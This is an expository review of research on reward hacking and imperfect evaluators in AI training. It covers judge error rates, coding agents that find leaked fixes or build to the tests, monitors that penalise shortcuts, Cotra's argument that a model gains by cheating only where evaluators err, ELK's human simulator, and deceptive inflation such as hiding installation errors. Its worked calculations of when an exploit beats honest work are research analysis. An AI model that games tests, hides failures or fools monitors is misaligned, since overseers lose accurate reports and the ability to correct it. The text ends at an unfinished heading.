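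Newer studies confirm that people miss many errors even when nobody has trained a model against them. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are short statements of what code should do. They rejected 26% of the correct assertions (false negatives) and accepted 51% of the incorrect ones (false positives), for a J of 0.23. They felt about equally confident judging both kinds. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments, for a J of 0.34.

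Training's effect on people seems less uniform than the 2024 figures suggest. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how often people made poor decisions after talking to an assistant in a marketplace task. After RLHF, paltering (misleading someone with statements that are literally true) did more harm, vague "weasel words" misled people less, and the harm from empty rhetoric did not change significantly.

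### The same judge facing a stronger model

An evaluator's accuracy depends on whose work it is judging. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model.

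Weak models make mistakes that are easy to spot, such as contradicting themselves halfway through a solution. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its solution reads well even though the answer is wrong. Zhou and colleagues found the same decline in nearly all their judges and in all three subjects they tested.

The judge's approvals can become more trustworthy even as this happens. As an invented example, suppose the weak model is right 40% of the time and the strong one 80%, and the judge approves 90% of the weak model's right answers and 95% of the strong model's. About 35% of the weak model's approved answers would be wrong, but only 18% of the strong model's, because the strong model makes fewer mistakes. That is better for someone choosing which answers to use, but the judge is less useful for training because J falls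 from 0.58 to 0.12, which means it hardly distinguishes the strong model's good answers from its bad ones.

Judges reject right answers more often on harder problems. They tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and on hard problems their own solutions are often wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that judges in this study rejected 49.0% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Developers generally want to train strong models on hard problems, where this kind of judge does worst.

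### Accuracy during training

Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not successive stages of one model's training, so Gupta and Joshi treat it as a hypothesis that evaluators with an answer key become less accurate during training. They have some direct evidence that this happens to evaluators without an answer key. In one experiment, a weak judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria it newly credited, the share it credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. In another experiment, the model graded its own answers, marking an answer right if it matched the most common answer in its group. The accuracy of these scores fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average score kept rising.

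Decline is not inevitable, as Zhang's short runs showed, and the largest falls occur when the model has found something it can repeat.

*The Verification Horizon* contains the clearest example from software. The Qwen Team trained a model on software repairs, using test results as the reward. They had already deleted the later project history, which could reveal the fix, and cut off internet access for tasks that did not need it. Attempts that tampered with the tests now passed less often than average. But in 4.3% of attempts, the model found the published solution by other means, and these attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall.

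The team then trained with a monitor, a program that reads the record of each attempt and lowers the reward for suspicious steps such as looking up the original fix. The averages below cover three benchmarks.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed without triggering the monitor | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed but triggered the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |

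A developer who looked only at the test results would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, but about two in five of its passes involved a shortcut. Late in that training run, its passes without shortcuts fell sharply while its test results held up.

The second column probably makes the monitor look more effective than it was, because the same monitor both imposed the penalty and counted the shortcuts. It would count a trick it did not detect as a clean pass. To address this, the Qwen Team had an AI reviewer regularly search recent attempts for new tricks and add them to the monitor's list.

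### Whether checking keeps pace

The Qwen Team conclude from experience like this that writing complex software has become easier for AI than checking it reliably, and that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves. In their work on web pages, judges that looked at screenshots and source code gave higher scores to longer code, so the model wrote more and more of it. A judge that clicked through the working page did not have this problem.

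Whole software projects are even harder to check. The team asked AI evaluators to pick the best of up to four versions of a project, using the original project's tests as the standard. Claude Opus 4.7 chose correctly 70.4% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 54.5%, where random choice among four would give 25%. In some of the failures, evaluators read the code without running it, fixed bugs before grading, or made excuses for a failed test. Better instructions raised one evaluator's result from 57.9% to 67.4%, but an even longer list of rules lowered it to 59.6%.

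This evidence supports the claim about fixed evaluators better than the broader claim that checking is falling behind. In each case the team restored a useful reward by changing the evaluator, and stronger models generally made better evaluators. The team also cites Rice's theorem, a 1953 result implying that no program can decide for every other program whether it does what it should. But that limit would hold even if AI models never improved, so it provides little evidence about whether checking is falling behind.

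The benefits of retraining an evaluator may not last, however. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers retrained an AI judge on the tricks that had fooled it, and its false positives during training fell from an average of 655 to 42. A new search then found other tricks that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

### Why the remaining errors are hard to find

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that optimisation itself concentrates mistakes where reviewers will miss them. The paper is about plans to have AI agents carry out alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. Some tasks in this research, such as deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about future models, have no clear standard of success, and people's judgement on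 them is systematically flawed.

If an AI system is rewarded for winning people's approval, training discourages the mistakes they notice but not the ones they overlook, which it may reward. The errors left in the finished research will therefore tend to be ones that people overlook. Another round of human review will not help much if the new reviewers have the same blind spots.

Training can lower the share of errors that reviewers catch, even if they are as careful as ever and no new subtle errors appear. In a hypothetical example, an AI agent's reports contain 80 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%, so they catch 74 of the 100. Training then eliminates 70 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. Reviewers now catch 11 of the remaining 30, so their catch rate has fallen from 74% to about 37%.

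The reports in this example have improved, with 19 undetected errors instead of 26. The danger is that reviewers will rely on the old catch rate. If they find 11 errors and still believe they catch 74%, they will conclude that they missed about 4, when they missed 19.

Bowkis and colleagues suspect that the real situation could be worse, because continued training might also make errors increasingly hard to spot. They argue this without measurements, and they acknowledge that many of the errors current models make are fairly easy to catch. Human researchers also write to convince reviewers, so the claim is only that AI research will be optimised more heavily for approval. In most fields, later experiments expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can rely on this, because a system wrongly judged safe could be released before anyone finds the error.

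### What an accuracy figure should state

Gupta and Joshi recommend that developers report both of the evaluator's error rates, or J with a margin of error, on outputs from the model being trained, at the start and end of training. They also ask developers to state the evaluator's exact version and settings, and to try to fool AI judges, because an ordinary sample may not contain the trigger that a model will eventually find.

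A catch rate alone doesn't show how accurate a reviewer is, because a reviewer who objects to everything catches every error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30. All seven errors that no system found were deletions of information. The study did not measure false positives, so its results don't show how well any of the systems would separate good papers from bad.

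*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026) tested AI reviewers on software patches and warns that its false alarm rates are uncertain because only 35 of the patches were correct. A reviewer that approved all 35 could still wrongly flag about 10% of correct patches in the long run.

A reported error rate should also come with a definition of good work. *SWE-Gate* (2026) found that many software repairs pass the functional tests but break requirements that the project's maintainers had raised in review, so the tests have a higher false positive rate by the maintainers' standard. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) used as its standard the flaws that human reviewers had flagged in instruction files for coding agents. Two AI reviewers that wrote detailed reviews found 3.9% and 3.2% of these flaws. One praised the folder structure in a file, even though the file referred to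 a folder that did not exist.

Even careful measurements of an evaluator's accuracy only roughly predict the results of training. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that works through a checklist and is less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark, yet produced better models when used in training.

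## When fooling the evaluator earns more than honest work

An evaluator's error rates are not enough to settle whether exploiting it pays, because that also depends on how often honest work succeeds. An honest attempt can win approval in two ways: the model gets the answer right and the evaluator recognises it, or the model makes a mistake and the evaluator misses it. Adding the two gives:

honest approval rate = (chance of being right × approval rate for right answers) + (chance of being wrong × approval rate for honest mistakes)

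An exploit wins approval at its own false positive rate, which can be much higher than the evaluator's average.

Suppose a model solves 60% of its tasks. The evaluator approves 90% of right answers, 30% of honest mistakes, and 70% of outputs that use a certain exploit. Honest work then wins approval 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66% of the time, less often than the exploit. If the model solves 80% of its tasks, the approval rate for honest work rises to 78%, which is higher than the exploit's. The two rates are equal when the model solves two-thirds of its tasks.

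A more accurate evaluator does not always favour honest work. For the model that solves 60% of the tasks, honest work's approval rate rises to 72% and overtakes the exploit's if the evaluator stops rejecting right answers. If the evaluator instead catches every honest mistake but approves the exploit as often as before, honest work falls to 54% and the exploit's lead grows from 4 points to 16, even though the evaluator's average error rate has fallen. Stricter marking does, however, give the model more to gain from avoiding mistakes. Honest work also falls to 54% if the model notices its mistakes and admits them, but the evaluator gives no credit for admitting them.

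### Hard tasks and long ones

Honest work is approved less often on harder tasks, while the exploit's approval rate often stays the same. Stored answers pass five tests as easily on a hard problem as on a simple one. In the example, as the chance that honest work is right falls towards zero, its approval rate falls towards 30%, while the exploit's stays at 70%. With the same model and evaluator, honesty can therefore earn more on easy tasks and exploitation more on hard ones.

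Training also changes these figures. A model usually gets better at its tasks, so an exploit that at first earns more than honest work may later earn less, as seems to have happened with the "python" trigger that worked 80% of the time. But a model that has switched to an exploit gets less practice at honest work, and may never succeed at it often enough to earn more that way.

Several experiments fit the prediction about difficulty. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on standard and hard versions of a set of multi-step computer tasks. The hard version had more data, decoys and tighter limits but offered the same exploits, and a successful honest run took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 for the standard version. All 13 models exploited the hard version more often. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5,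 although a rise as small as Claude's could be due to chance in any single model. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) made three puzzle games harder in five steps, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Cheating increased at each step for most of the five models and most of the games. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which tested eight models on twenty programming tasks, more models tended to cheat on the tasks at the edge of what the models could solve.

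These models had finished training and received no reward during the tests, so the results show how they behave, not how much reward that behaviour would have earned. The results also suggest that cheating becomes more likely gradually, even though the reward calculation has a sharp break-even point. *Breaking Bad* (2026) traced an internal signal that a task is going badly and found that it rises during a run before the model cheats. The signal made cheating more likely as it rose, but there was no fixed level at which cheating began.

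A difficult task can give a model reason to cheat, but the model also needs an exploit within reach. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 17 models each attempted 38 tasks. They cheated in 30.5% of attempts at general research steps, such as certifying a model, and in 2.9% of attempts at more specialised tasks. The kind of task explained much more of the variation in cheating than the choice of model did.

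Differences in effort can also make an exploit more rewarding than honest work. Not all reward schemes penalize effort, but time limits and caps on length have a similar effect, because a long honest attempt may reach the limit before it finishes. In one of Thaman's tasks, which asked for certain entries from a large log, the honest route took about eight tool calls. In one run, o3 found a file of answers left behind by the grader and finished in two. If we apply those counts to the example where the model solves 80% of its tasks, and subtract 2 points of approval for each call, honest work drops from 78 to 62 and the exploit from 70 to 66, so the exploit now scores higher. Any penalty above about 1.3 points per call would have the same effect.

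Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, detect exploits by testing how much reasoning a model needs to earn the reward. They cut its written reasoning short and make the model answer at once. A model that had learned to copy a leaked answer could earn the reward after a small part of its reasoning, while an honest model needed nearly all of it.

### Honest except where cheating pays

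So far the model has had to choose between honest work and the exploit once and for all. It could do better by working honestly and using the exploit only when it has failed. With the same evaluator as before, and a model that always knows whether it has failed, the approval rates are:

| Tasks the model can solve | Always honest | Always exploit | Exploit only after failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87% | 70% | 89% |
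| 80% | 78% | 70% | 86% |
| 60% | 66% | 70% | 82% |
| 10% | 36% | 70% | 72% |

The last column has the highest value in every row, even where honesty beats constant exploitation, because after a failure the choice is between 70% for the exploit and 30% for an honest mistake.

Ajeya Cotra made a general argument of this kind in 2022. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures*, imagines a company that trains a very capable model on human feedback across many kinds of tasks and takes only basic safety measures. The essay goes on to argue that such a model would probably try to seize control from people, but the part about incentives stands on its own. It has four premises:

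1. Somewhere in training, the evaluators make systematic mistakes.
2. The model can tell where.
3. In those places, misleading the evaluators earns more than honesty.
4. Everywhere else, the model can behave honestly and earn what an honest model earns.

If all four hold, the strategy that Cotra calls "playing the training game" dominates honesty, meaning it does at least as well in every situation and better in some. Honesty can at best tie, and only if the developers remove every training situation where the model could see that dishonesty would earn more reward. Cotra gives the example of a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s. If it discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would earn more reward by hiding or softening the discovery than by reporting it.

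Every kind of evaluator in use makes systematic mistakes, but the argument that fooling the evaluator pays holds only if those mistakes fall on tasks in the training run. Developers could train only on questions whose answers they can establish beyond doubt, but this would teach the model nothing about other questions. In the *Appendices* to the essay, Cotra accepts that demanding proofs or demonstrations would probably work well in mathematics and physics, but doubts that it would in policy or economics, where even careful studies leave room for interpretation. Cotra also considers using several levels of evaluators, with 6th graders checking what the model tells 3rd graders, 9th graders checking what it tells 6th graders, and so on. The model might learn that someone better informed is always watching. But there is a highest level, and a model that knew this could aim to satisfy the evaluators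 at that level.

In simple cases, models can tell where an evaluator's blind spots are. When Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of mathematics problems with and without a loophole, it learned to cheat on the problems that had one. Some evidence suggests that training also makes models more attentive to evaluation in general. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reasoning about the grading became more common across successive versions of o3. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can amplify behaviour that depends on oversight.

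Knowing a grader's blind spots takes much more than noticing the grader, though, and a model that shares an evaluator's false belief cannot exploit that belief. But Cotra's premise is stronger than necessary for the incentive to exist, because the models that learned to write "python" did not have to understand the evaluator.

Misleading evaluators benefits a model only if the exploit wins approval more often than honest work would in the same situation. An exploit that works half the time doesn't help a model that is usually right, and penalties after detection reduce its value further. For a model that has already failed, an exploit can work much less often and still help, because it only has to win approval more often than an honest mistake would.

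**Can the model be honest everywhere else without losing approvals?** The premise assumes that the model can tell the situations apart without effort or error. Suppose the model that solves 80% of its tasks is unsure which answers are right. In 100 tasks, it has 20 wrong answers and 80 right ones. Replacing a wrong answer with the exploit raises its chance of approval by 40 points, and replacing a right one lowers it by 20. If the model suspects and replaces 70% of its wrong answers and 40% of its right ones, on average it gains 5.6 approvals and loses 6.4, so it would have earned more by being honest throughout.

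At this success rate, switching earns more than honest work only if the model is more than twice as likely to suspect a wrong answer as a right one. If the model solves 95% of its tasks, it has to be nearly ten times as likely. If it solves 60%, even switching at random earns more. Honesty can therefore earn more than switching when a model is good at its task and poor at spotting its own failures, which contradicts the claim that honesty can at best earn the same. Exploits that always win approval are an exception, because using one in place of a right answer loses nothing.

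Cotra concedes part of this in the *Appendices*. Developers can stage opportunities to cheat and punish a model that takes them. Because the model won't always be able to tell staged opportunities from real ones, it will probably pass up some cheating it could have got away with. Cotra replies that the model would still cheat when it was confident enough, and that a more capable model would be confident more often. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) offers some support for this, citing evidence that models can estimate whether their own answers are right and that larger models do it better. But more capable models also fail less, so they need better judgement before switching is worthwhile. Which effect is larger probably varies by task.

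The argument therefore holds only approximately for a real exploiter, though it is sound for an ideal one. The advantage may also be tiny. If one task in a thousand offers an opportunity worth 40 points, watching for it adds 0.04 points to the average, and an average loss of 0.04 points from watching would cancel that. Cotra thinks it would be "dangerous and brittle" to count on training to miss a higher-scoring strategy, but whether training finds the highest-scoring strategy is a separate question from which strategy scores highest.

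### Reporting the truth or predicting what a person would say

The same tie appears in a system that only answers questions. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that protects a diamond by operating a vault full of machinery. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people judge each plan by the predicted video. Some plans would produce a reassuring video even though a thief had swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some form represent the tampering. The developers therefore add a reporter, which they train to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal calculations.

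Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator describes what the predictor represents about the diamond. The human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions.

People supply the training answers, in situations simple enough for them to judge. The two reporters give identical answers when people are right, but when people are wrong, the simulator copies the mistake and the translator loses marks. If people mislabel 10 questions out of 1,000, the translator matches 990 labels and the simulator matches all 1,000, so training that scores only agreement with people's answers can never favour the translator. Later, on a plan too complicated for people to follow, the simulator reports that the diamond is safe because that is what a person would think.

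Better labels help up to a point. If the person labelling the data had tampered with the vault themselves, they would know what really happened, and a reporter that simulated the people watching would get some answers wrong. But a reporter could instead simulate a more thorough person who checks for every trick a human could think of. That reporter would match all the labels and still miss a trick that depends on physics no human understands.

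In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the problem, offered prizes for training methods that would favour the translator. Its *ELK prize results* sorts most of the 197 proposals into families and gives counterexamples to each family. One family rewarded a reporter if its answers changed along with events the camera doesn't show. A reporter could pass that test by using the hidden details as a source of randomness to choose among the possibilities a person would consider. The counterexamples only had to be conceivable, so they show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it would fail on a real model.

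*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves theorems about this problem for "robustly capable" agents, which earn the highest possible score however their circumstances change. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favour one robustly capable agent over another may produce a simulator, so it cannot guarantee an honest agent.

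No actual model is robustly capable, and a limited one might never learn a rare error. Friedl and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently capable and well-informed agent gives true answers exactly when it is honest, so correct marking rewards honesty during training. But correct marking cannot determine how the agent answers questions outside training that the evaluator would get wrong.

The impossibility result covers methods that depend only on an agent's behaviour, but some researchers look inside the model. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity could usually still recover the right answer. This is good evidence that a model can represent the right answer internally while giving a false one, although these models'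 errors followed a deliberately simple rule. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* instead varies the quality of oversight during training and tells the model how good that oversight is, in the hope that the model will later answer as it would for an ideal evaluator.

### Evaluators who see only part of the work

An evaluator can reason sensibly and still reward the wrong behaviour if it does not see everything the model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies evaluators who see part of what happened, form a belief about the rest, and tend to prefer whichever attempt seems better on that belief. Standard training from human feedback does not account for the missing information, so it maximises a policy's apparent value (the evaluator's average estimate of how well things went) rather than its true value.

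The evaluator may overestimate some attempts and underestimate others. Averaged over everything a policy does:

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) uses the name "evaluation error" for the difference on the left. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which a policy can go wrong, both by comparison with the policy that is truly best:

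- **Deceptive inflation:** the evaluator overestimates the policy's work more, and its apparent value is higher.
- **Overjustification:** the evaluator underestimates the policy's work less, but its true value is lower. The policy has paid too much to make a good impression.

One theorem compares a policy with the highest apparent value to one with the highest true value, when neither policy has both. If the same events always look the same to the evaluator, the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

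The policy that looks best to the evaluator has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the policy that is actually best, so its apparent value minus its true value is larger. This can happen only if the evaluator overestimates more or underestimates less. More overestimation together with a higher apparent value is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower true value is called overjustification. The proof assumes nothing about what the model understands or intends.

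Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an assistant that installs software for a user who sees only a log. In an example with invented numbers, a failed installation is worth −2 to the user if the log shows the error, and −3 if the error is hidden, because the user has to discover the problem later. An empty log could also mean that the assistant never tried, which is worth 0. If the user thinks there is a one-in-three chance that an empty log hides a failure, the user will rate that log at −1 on average. Hiding the error then earns more than showing it, and this remains true as long as the user puts the chance of a hidden failure below two in three.

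General suspicion can also lead to worse results, as a second installation shows. This one always works and prints no message. It is worth 6 if done quietly and 5 if done with a long log that the user would rather not read. A user who thinks silence has a 70% chance of meaning success, and otherwise assumes that the assistant skipped the job, values the quiet installation at 4.2. The assistant therefore earns more by producing the unwanted log, which is overjustification even though it deceives nobody. If the user trusted silence completely, skipping the job would look as good as doing it.

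One remedy is to account for what the evaluator could not see. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) says that the failures Lang and colleagues describe occur in ordinary training "without any safeguards", which does not model the evaluator's beliefs correctly. Lang and colleagues tried the remedy in four small simulations where standard training had chosen badly. Training with a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs found the best behaviour in three of them, once by what they consider luck. In the fourth, the feedback did not contain enough information, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. No number of ratings could therefore show how much the user would mind the difference.

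The gap between apparent and true value would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly about the consequences. Such an evaluator would estimate the policy's value correctly without watching it. Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic. It is especially hard to achieve during training, when the policy keeps changing and the evaluator's expectations come from earlier versions of it.

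## Effort withdrawn from what is not measured

A model can also gain without misleading anyone, by working on whatever the evaluator scores and neglecting the rest. The five tests for the date-sorting function don't check whether the code is readable or gives a useful error message for a date it can't interpret. A model that ignores both qualities loses no reward, and it gets more if ignoring them frees words and steps for passing the tests.

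### Paying teachers by test scores

Economists have analysed this problem in human employees. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking so that they could drill the basic skills in the tests.

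In the model, an employer (the principal) pays a worker (the agent) a fixed wage plus a commission on measured performance. The worker divides attention between two tasks, and the employer can measure only the first. The best commission on the first task is:

commission = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂) ÷ (1 + a term for risk)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more attention to each task. C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂ is the attention the second task loses for each unit the first gains, so the formula subtracts the value of the lost attention. Suppose a unit of attention is worth 10 on basic skills and 8 on creative thinking, and each extra unit spent on basic skills takes half a unit from creative thinking. Ignoring risk, the best commission is 10 − (8 × 0.5) = 6. If teaching basic skills instead made creative thinking easier to teach, C₁₂ would be negative and the best commission would be above 10.

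Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus for work that can be measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a building contractor whose punctuality the homeowner can measure but whose care the homeowner can't. Any bonus for punctuality draws all the contractor's attention away from care. The proof assumes that the job is worthless without care, and that the contractor will do some work for a fixed wage, up to the point where it becomes unpleasant.

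### Measured and unmeasured qualities

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI systems. In their model, an output has several qualities, and the evaluator measures only some of them. The AI system has a fixed amount of effort to divide among them, and extra effort on any one quality brings diminishing returns. It divides its effort as if each quality had an "effective weight":

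- measured quality: λ × reward weight + (1 − λ) × true weight
- unmeasured quality: (1 − λ) × true weight

The true weight is how much the designers value the quality. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, and the rest of its behaviour comes from the designers' goals, which it has absorbed. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing the system's behaviour with and without evaluation.

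Their distortion index is the effective weight divided by the true weight. For every unmeasured quality it equals 1 − λ, the lowest value the index can take. They prove that unmeasured qualities get less effort than the designers would choose, and that the output is worth less than it could have been. They conclude that reward hacking is a "structural equilibrium", whatever the training method.

Suppose the designers give two qualities a true weight of 1 each, but the evaluator measures only the first, with a reward weight of 1. If λ is 0.5, the effective weights are 1 and 0.5. If each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, the best split of effort is proportional to the squares of the effective weights, 1 to 0.25, so 80% goes to the measured quality and 20% to the other.

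| Arrangement | Effort on first and second quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator measures neither | 50% and 50% | 1.414 |
| Evaluator measures the first, λ = 0.5 | 80% and 20% | 1.342 |
| Evaluator measures the first, λ = 1 | 100% and 0% | 1.000 |
| Evaluator measures both equally | 50% and 50% | 1.414 |

When λ is 0.5, a large shift in effort reduces the value by only 5%, because the first units of effort on the neglected quality are the most productive.

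The index correctly ranks equally valuable qualities that respond to effort in the same way. Wang and Huang also use it to predict whether a quality will get too much effort (an index above 1) or too little (below 1), but the example contradicts this. If the reward weight falls to 0.9, the measured quality has an index of 0.95 and should get too little effort, yet it still gets 78% instead of the ideal 50%. Whether a quality gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other qualities.

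### Longer answers with more mistakes

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found this kind of neglect in a model trained on medical questions. During training, an accurate AI judge scored each answer against a list of criteria (a rubric) written for that question. Three leading AI models then compared answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the earlier model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

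On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics may explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. Listing what a good answer should include is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. The link between the weights and the decline is a correlation, and AI models gave the quality scores, but the trained model did write longer answers with more false claims.

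A rubric that mentions a quality may still give it too little weight. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026), the total reward kept rising during training while scores on the conciseness criteria steadily fell.

### More tools and less coverage

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as AI systems gain tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check (did the system use it correctly?), and so does each pair of tools that interact (did it pass the right output from one to the other?). With T tools, the number of qualities is at least:

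T + α × T(T − 1) ÷ 2

where α is the share of pairs that interact. If α is 0.2 and the evaluator can afford one check per tool, it covers 10 of 19 qualities with 10 tools, 100 of 1,090 with 100 tools, and about 1% of them with 1,000 tools. Coverage approaches zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs.

The arithmetic is right, but Wang and Huang's earlier proof doesn't establish their conclusion that distortion must grow as coverage shrinks. In the square-root example, with the same weights and 100 equally valuable qualities, measuring one quality loses only 0.5% of the value. The loss peaks at 5.7% when the evaluator measures a third of the qualities, and is zero when it measures none. If the one measured quality instead has a reward weight of 100, equal to the combined value of all the qualities, it takes 99% of the effort and the loss is 80%. Low coverage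 is therefore dangerous when the reward's full weight is concentrated on the few qualities that the evaluator measures. Training with GRPO may be closer to this case, because it rescales the scores in each group and so pushes about as hard on a narrow reward as on a broad one.

Counting qualities also doesn't measure their importance. Wang and Huang accept that the number depends on how an analyst divides quality up, but reply that their results require only that some quality goes unmeasured. That answers the objection to their first result, but not to the one about coverage. An analyst who splits "readable code" into ten smaller qualities lowers the coverage without changing the code or the tests. And if most of the 990 interactions in the example rarely matter, checking the other 100 qualities might capture nearly all the value.

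One evaluator could cover every interaction at once by scoring the whole result. Wang and Huang disagree, arguing that a single score is one dimension of feedback and so controls only one of the many qualities. But a single score can depend on all of them. In the two-quality example, a score equal to the sum of both qualities produces the ideal 50–50 split. The difficulty is building a judge whose score reflects everything that matters.

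They propose testing the claim by giving the same model more tools and measuring the qualities that nobody evaluates, but they have not run the experiment.

### When good work is the cheapest way to score

Neglect in equilibrium depends on qualities competing for effort, so it isn't inevitable. Economists call two tasks substitutes when effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and complements when it makes further effort on the other easier. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI systems. Wang and Huang give each quality a separate share of a fixed budget, so every quality is a substitute for every other. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that the main version of their model excludes complements in the same way.

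Suppose an hour of careful programming adds 1 point to the test score and 1 point to readability, while an hour of hasty patching adds 0.8 points to the test score and nothing to readability. A system that maximizes only its test score will program carefully, which also improves readability. If patching adds 1.2 points instead, the same system will patch. A system with λ = 0.5 would still program carefully, because readability gets half weight and an hour of careful programming is therefore worth 1.5 points.

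Wang and Huang acknowledge that effort on measured qualities can also improve unmeasured ones, but argue that some neglect remains as long as the two are imperfectly correlated. A classroom example in Kleinberg and Raghavan's *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) shows that this neglect is not inevitable. A teacher wants students to study but sees only their test and homework scores. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each score. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test score only, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 to the homework score only.

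If the grade depends only on the test, an hour of cheating adds 3 points and an hour of studying adds 2. If each score counts for half, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of either kind of cheating adds 1.5. Studying is then the better use of the student's time, even though it is not the fastest way to raise either score and the teacher never measures learning. This holds as long as neither score counts for more than two-thirds of the grade. If an hour of cheating added 5 points to a score instead of 3, no weighting would make studying the better choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, some grading scheme can induce the intended work exactly when no mix of other activities would do at least as well on every measure with less effort.

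Experiments can test whether software's unscored qualities compete with its scored ones. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two commercial coding agents to rebuild a data table as a library, a package of code that other programmers could reuse. In six runs, the agents had no access to the 222 tests and delivered real but unfinished libraries that passed 148 to 189 of them. In another twelve runs, the agents could run the tests but not read them, and eleven of those runs passed 221 or all 222.

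The tests checked a demonstration program that was supposed to use the library. In seven of the twelve runs, the agent built at least one of four main features directly into the demonstration, leaving the library's version unused or missing. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling library code. In one of these runs, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed, while 12 of the 29 failed in a run that used its library.

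Four runs kept the library intact and still got a perfect score of 222. But even these left out the agent's own tests and the file needed to publish the library, both of which the same agent had included in all three of its runs without access to the scoring tests. There were only 18 runs, and the agents received no reward during the experiment. Still, the results show that an agent may neglect unscored work even when it could do that work and get a perfect score.

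Maintainability is another quality that tests don't directly measure. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) describes cases in which human and AI code both pass the first task's tests, but a later change succeeds only on the human version. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, looked for this problem in 1,996 pairs of runs, giving an agent the same task once on developers' code and once on code that included its own earlier changes. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks on their own code. The disadvantage disappeared when that code passed all the earlier tests and had not already solved the new task. In those cases, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, with a margin of error that included zero. For these mostly small changes, agent code that was correct seems to have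 been maintainable too.

### When to measure less

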